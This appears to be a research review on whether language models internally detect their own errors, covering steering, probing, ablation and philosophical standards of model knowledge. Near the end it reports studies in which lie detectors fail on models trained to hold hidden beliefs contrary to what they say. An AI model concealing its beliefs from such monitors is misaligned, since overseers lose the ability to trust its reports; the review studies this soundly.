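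The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a small but real alignment. They found values of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. The value was almost the same before and after Gemma's instruction training.

However, the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the weight vectors for different words were of equal length and at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 between the two directions. The consistency across models may therefore come mainly from using the same lists.

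A second detection direction, which did not depend on chosen words, was the average difference between the hidden states for invented and real entities. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Adding it to the hidden states made the model refuse less often. This is possible because the direction reflects how questions about invented and real entities differ, not how answered and refused questions differ.

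#### A format that is easy to control

For contrast, Galeone and colleagues studied a choice of format. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block marks. They subtracted the unembedding weights for the code-block mark from those for the opening brace of plain JSON and added the result in layers 20 to 25. This removed the marks from every answer, while none of 100 random directions of the same size had any effect. They could also use the same direction to detect which format the model was about to use.

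This success is unsurprising, because the direction is built to raise the logit of one opening token and lower that of the other. Adding it near the end of the model comes close to choosing the first token directly. But the model needs to refuse only questions about invented countries, and no single opening token can ensure that.

#### A partial fix

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and added the result:

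new direction = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × refusal component

The refusal component is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. On a harder set of questions about plausible but made-up things, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

The rotation may have contributed little. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 questions without steering, 17 with the unrotated detection direction and 18 with the rotated one. The unrotated direction was not tested on the harder questions. In another test, the unrotated direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent without causing any wrongful refusals. Calling it a "failed control" is therefore too strong, although it is already partly a refusal direction because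 it promotes openings such as "Unfortunately".

When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "unknown" on trivia questions, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that the model usually repeated. Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when the model had given the right one in another attempt.

#### Why the angle does not predict control

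Galeone and colleagues rejected the idea that a small angle between the detection and control directions means a behaviour is easy to steer. They controlled the format perfectly, even though the detection direction they built for it from hidden states was also nearly at right angles to the control direction.

The two directions that detected invented entities both separated the groups almost perfectly, even though they were about 83 degrees apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can pick up the same distinction, so the angle to any one of them reveals little.

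The models' behaviour confirms that the angle is a poor guide to whether a model uses the signal. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20, close to Gemma's, but refused all the questions about invented entities, so information about whether an entity exists must have reached its output despite the large angle. Galeone and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which is whether the direction that changes the behaviour can also detect the condition. The format direction did this almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

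### A wrong count written late in the model

Researchers can also look for the component that produces the wrong answer, rather than steer the model towards the right one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet in Llama-3.2-1B, a probe at the last token could read the list's length almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, including where the wrong answer appeared.

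The probe may have read only the length of the prompt. Each additional apple makes the prompt one token longer, and the test prompts were otherwise the same. Adding different amounts of unrelated text would vary the length independently of the number of apples.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer arises. This method applies the unembedding to hidden states in earlier layers, which gives a provisional prediction for each layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number was 10 at the input to layer 26, and that layer's feed-forward block changed it to 14. Venkatesh concludes that such blocks overwrite a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

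The provisional numbers support this only in part. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number entering the block was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so it was correct for ten apples but did not track the count in general. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block changed 12 to 8, but 12 was already wrong.

#### Removing the block

Ablation is a more direct test. Setting the suspected block in Llama-3.2-1B to zero left the answer for ten apples at 8 and changed the answer for twelve from 8 to 16. The block affects some answers, but removing it never produced a correct one.

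The results for Llama-3.2-3B are better. Venkatesh replaced the output of the layer 26 block with its average from lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the block replaced | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The answers are correct for three of the lists and off by one for the others, so the output follows the count fairly closely without the block's usual contribution. The replacement itself may have helped, because the average comes from lists of ten words and could carry information about that number. Setting the block to zero, which adds no such information, also shifted the logits towards the correct answer for every list, but the answer for ten apples remained 14.

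Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and the same block then favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. The model can therefore count to ten, and the block contributes to the error when only spaces separate the words. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B, so the evidence that it counts correctly and then overwrites the count is much weaker.

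### Values from earlier in the text

A model may also have to retrieve a value and ignore a more recent one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", and then asked for KEY1. The text between the statements repeated the wrong word several times, and when it was 256 tokens long, Qwen2.5-3B was often wrong. When the model chose a wrong word from the roughly 50 candidates, a probe on its final hidden state recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

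The right word may have been the model's second most probable output, since the unembedding uses the same hidden state as the probe. Comparing the probe's prediction with that second candidate would show how much the probe adds. With 512 tokens of intervening text, the probe's accuracy fell to 39 percent, so the information itself became weaker or harder to extract.

Patching was easier to interpret here than in the mathematics experiment, because the paired prompts differed only in the intervening text and their other words were in the same positions. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the output of the layer 25 attention heads from a prompt without the repeated distractor restored 36 percent of the right answer's lost lead. Doing the same with that layer's feed-forward block reduced the lead, which means that the block's original output favoured the right word more than its replacement did. Karim and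 colleagues conclude that late attention layers retrieve the right value and late feed-forward blocks corrupt it, but the feed-forward result is weak evidence for the second claim.

They also restated the correct value every 128 tokens, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 when there were 1,024 tokens of intervening text. This result shows that the distance was a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the model still had the value without the reminders.

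### Recognising the need for a tool

Deciding whether to use a calculator or search engine also requires a model to respond to its own limits. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as needing a tool for a question if it fails at least once in ten attempts without one. By this definition, four models made the wrong choice on 27 to 54 percent of arithmetic problems and 31 to 42 percent of factual questions, either calling a tool they didn't need or failing to call one they did.

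Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked, but their directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model selects its next action. They conclude that models usually detect the need for a tool but fail to act on it. However, Galeone and colleagues' results show that one signal can influence another even when the angle between their directions is large. The need probe may also have detected difficult problems from their form, since longer calculations are harder.

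Steering along the action probe's direction corrected 66 to 100 percent of the wrong choices. This is good evidence that the direction can control whether the model calls a tool, but the researchers already knew which way to steer in each case.

They also let the need probe make the decision, forcing a tool call when it predicted a need and blocking one otherwise. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, wrong choices fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. Much of this gain did not require a probe, because the model needed the calculator for only 14.5 percent of all the arithmetic problems, and never calling it would have been wrong about that often. The probe's advantage over never calling the calculator was larger for Llama-3.1-8B. Wrong choices fell from 37.8 to 14.8 percent, while never calling it would have been wrong about 41 percent of the time.

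This shows that an outside system can use the need signal, but it doesn't show that the model does. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction because a model's recognition of need has no output of its own to observe. However, they could have observed whether steering changed how often the model called tools. If adding the need direction made calls more frequent and adding random directions of the same size did not, that would show that the signal can influence the model's choice.

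## When a detectable signal counts as knowledge

Whether Qwen3-8B "knew" that it needed a calculator in Cheng and colleagues' experiment depends on what knowledge requires. Researchers in this field rely on at least three standards, often without saying which:

- Readable: someone can read the information from the model's states.
- Used: the model's own processing uses it as information about the error.
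- Available: the model can draw on it in what it reports, how it reasons and what it chooses.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, similarly distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses, and the information that reaches its self-assessment. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between the standards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts theories that define belief by internal representations with theories that define it by behaviour, and notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

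### Information that a probe can read

The readable standard draws on a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this view, probes are directly relevant to what a model represents.

But this standard is very easy to meet, since even a model that cannot add carries the information that "17 + 25 = 43" is wrong, and so does a sheet of paper with the sum on it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who says we are speaking figuratively when we say that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is. They don't think his point rules out beliefs in language models, because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

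If only information that a simple probe can extract counts as knowledge, the sheet of paper is excluded, but it is often unclear what the probe has extracted. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier for LLaMA-30B. It classified statements about scientific facts, a topic not in its training data, with 81 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored "not" would have scored about 20 percent, so this one seems to have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

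Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. Their more basic objection is that researchers can label only statements whose truth is not in dispute, and the true ones among these tend to share other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth. Arithmetic reduces this problem because researchers can label any sum, including one that nobody has ever written down. But if wrong results tend to be unusual numbers, a probe could learn to detect unusual numbers instead of errors.

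Training without labels does not solve the problem. In a method by Burns and colleagues, a probe learns to give a statement and its negation two scores that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Truth fits this pattern, but so do many other properties:

P(true and widely believed) + P(false or not widely believed) = 1

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts, accuracy was 50 to 57 percent. In two of the three layers, the probe had mostly learned to recognise negated sentences.

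More recent probes have similar difficulties. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The probes may have learned something other than truth, or the models may have represented the character's beliefs as true while playing the part.

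Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not show what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them to buy shares. A probe trained on correct labels can likewise reverse or recombine information in the hidden states.

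### Information that the model uses

The uncle example suggests that the model must also use the information in its own processing. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria, each with a test, for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property, such as whether a sum is wrong.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
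| Information | The states carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property |
| Use | The model uses this information to perform its task | Making the information less certain makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | A state could, in principle, represent the property wrongly | Moving a mistaken state towards the truth improves the output |

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that part of the hidden state from verb to noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. A model with no information about nouns and verbs could not misrepresent the word in this way. In Ye, Xu and colleagues' experiment, the small models that started calculating a quantity too early may be another case,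 because their hidden states often indicated that the quantity was ready to be calculated when it was not.

Both interventions must leave information about other properties almost unchanged, which is hard to do. In *The Validation Gap*, changing the digit-matching heads helped models catch wrong sums, but it also changed the information about whether the digits matched. By Harding's criteria, the experiment shows that the models use information about matching digits, but it doesn't show that these heads represent the sum as wrong.

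A test of whether the model uses the information must also reduce how much of it a probe can recover, for every kind of probe that could plausibly stand in for the model's later layers. Removing one linear direction may not be enough, because later layers could still recover the information non-linearly. No experiment can try every probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

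Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which helps clarify the claim that a model "knows but does not act". A signal about the wrong sum might affect the model's answer to "Is this sum correct?" but not the price it calculates. The model would then represent the error for the first task but not the second. If the signal affected nothing the model did, it would not count as knowledge under the use standard.

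In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to defining representation by task. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and a representation should similarly help explain behaviour across many tasks. Yetman asks whether the system can exploit the information, whether doing so enables robust behaviour related to what the state represents, and whether the state helps cause that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does not use that information. Much of what a probe can read from hidden states may likewise be information the model does not use.

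Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But a traveller who mistakes north for south on an accurate map will reliably get lost. Similarly, a model could represent an error correctly and still give a wrong answer because of how its later layers use the information. An intervention that fails to improve the answer therefore does not show that the model represented the error wrongly.

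*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds four requirements for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence means if a probe marks "17 + 25 = 43" as false, it should mark "17 + 25 is not 43" as true. Uniformity means the same probe should work for other subjects, such as geography. Orgad and colleagues' probes rarely transferred between tasks, which counts against uniformity. However, Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly practical requirement. A model might track the truth differently in each subject, but then researchers could not use one probe to read its beliefs about a new subject.

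Neither Harding nor Yetman offers a theory of knowledge. Harding's account covers components of a model, not what the whole model believes, and Yetman says a system need not have introspective access to its representations.

### Errors that do not reach the self-assessment

Agolli examines what can happen when a system uses information that its self-assessment cannot access. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something and also believes that its evidence does not justify that belief. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly infers from source code that a software library has a security flaw. A usually reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one tend to be defective. The warning is wrong this time, but the agent accepts it when assessing its own investigation, while still believing that the library has the flaw.

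Agolli argues that trying to fix this problem by making the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects can make the agent worse. This can happen if a signal about the quality of the agent's reasoning helps it decide what to keep but is not available to its self-assessment.

The argument uses an invented set of 1,000 conclusions that have all received a warning. The reasoning is sound for 100 of them and unsound for the other 900. The agent keeps a conclusion when the internal signal is present, and the conclusion passes the self-assessment when a separate check is favourable.

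| Internal signal | Separate check | Agent | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not favourable | Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But the veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37.

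The example also shows why an agent's self-assessment may not reveal what the agent is sensitive to. The agent keeps 95 of the 100 sound conclusions, but its self-assessment approves only 40 of them, so anyone relying on the self-assessment would greatly underestimate how well the agent distinguishes sound from unsound reasoning. In 19 other cases, the agent drops an unsound conclusion that its self-assessment approves, so it has responded to a defect that the self-assessment missed.

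The self-assessment is still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected in self-assessment are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 approved. Agolli therefore recommends that a rejection lead to further checks, and that it force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's choices. Training the agent's conclusions and self-assessments to agree would not be a safe alternative, because the agent could learn to approve everything it keeps.

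Agolli chose these numbers to show that such an agent is possible and does not claim that any current model is one. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which Gemma 3 12B's token probabilities predicted whether it would change an answer after receiving contrary advice. In the later study of self-checking, token probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma 3 27B would approve. Together, these results suggest that a signal could affect whether a model keeps an answer but not how it judges that answer, though they come from different models and tasks.

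They also concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and according to Agolli, no study has measured a signal for soundness. Agolli mentions research on implicit control and explicit metacognition in people as a precedent for the separation, but does not think it shows that people meet all the argument's conditions.

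Agolli suggests two interventions to test for the separation. The first changes the internal signal but not the warning, which should affect which conclusions the agent keeps but not its self-assessment. The second changes the evaluator's track record but not the signal, which should affect the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps conclusions with a strong signal.

### Three cases

The standards give different results for three simple versions of the folder problem.

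| Case | Readable | Used | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a probe responds to the wrong sum | Yes | No | No |
| A signal about the wrong sum changes the answer, but the model never mentions it | Yes, with a suitable probe | Yes | For choice, but not for report |
| The model says that the sum is wrong when someone asks | Yes | Yes, during the check | At least for report |

#### Only a probe responds

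A probe might flag "17 + 25 = 43" as an error even though changing the signal has no effect on what the model writes in the tasks tested. Calling this signal knowledge would blur the difference between a model that has checked the sum and one that merely stores its digits, and it would not help explain the model's answer. But the signal would still count as knowledge under the use standard if it affected a task that researchers had not tried.

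The readable standard is still the relevant one for building an alarm, because a probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the signal. But the alarm has to work on the model being monitored. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. All the detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

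#### The answer changes without a report

In the second case, the model reads 43, continues with 42 and gives the correct price of 84 dollars without comment. If interventions show that a signal about the wrong sum caused the recovery, that signal is knowledge under the use standard. Also requiring a report would exclude a signal that improved the answer. It would also make knowledge depend on how readily a model comments on mistakes. The reasoning models in Phan and colleagues' experiment recovered from errors far more often than they openly corrected them.

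But meeting the use standard doesn't show that the model could warn a user about the error or explain why it used 42. The correct price also doesn't show that the model used a signal about the error, because the model might have added 17 and 25 again without comparing the result with the 43 it had written.

#### A question produces the report

In the third case, the model writes "86 dollars". Someone then asks whether "17 + 25 = 43" is correct, and the model answers NO. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which are usually inactive but can become active, from occurrent judgements, which are active at a given moment. The model may have had a dispositional belief about the sum all along but made no judgement about the written line until someone asked.

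If knowledge required an active judgement, people would not know most of the facts they can recall when asked. But if any correct answer is enough, we can't distinguish a model that noticed an error in a sum and ignored it from one that never checked the sum. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a model asked about its beliefs need not consult an internal record of them, because it only has to produce a reasonable answer.

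Agolli similarly argues that if a model states a conclusion in reply to one prompt and calls it unjustified in reply to another, this alone does not show that it holds both attitudes. A belief should also serve as a premise in the model's further reasoning and guide what it does.

Researchers could therefore let the model continue after it answers NO. If it now calculates 84 dollars, the information has become available for reasoning as well as for reporting the error. If it gives 86 again, the information has not carried over to the calculation. In either case, researchers would need to examine and alter the hidden states from the first run, before the question prompted it to check, to find out whether the model had already registered the error when it wrote "86 dollars".
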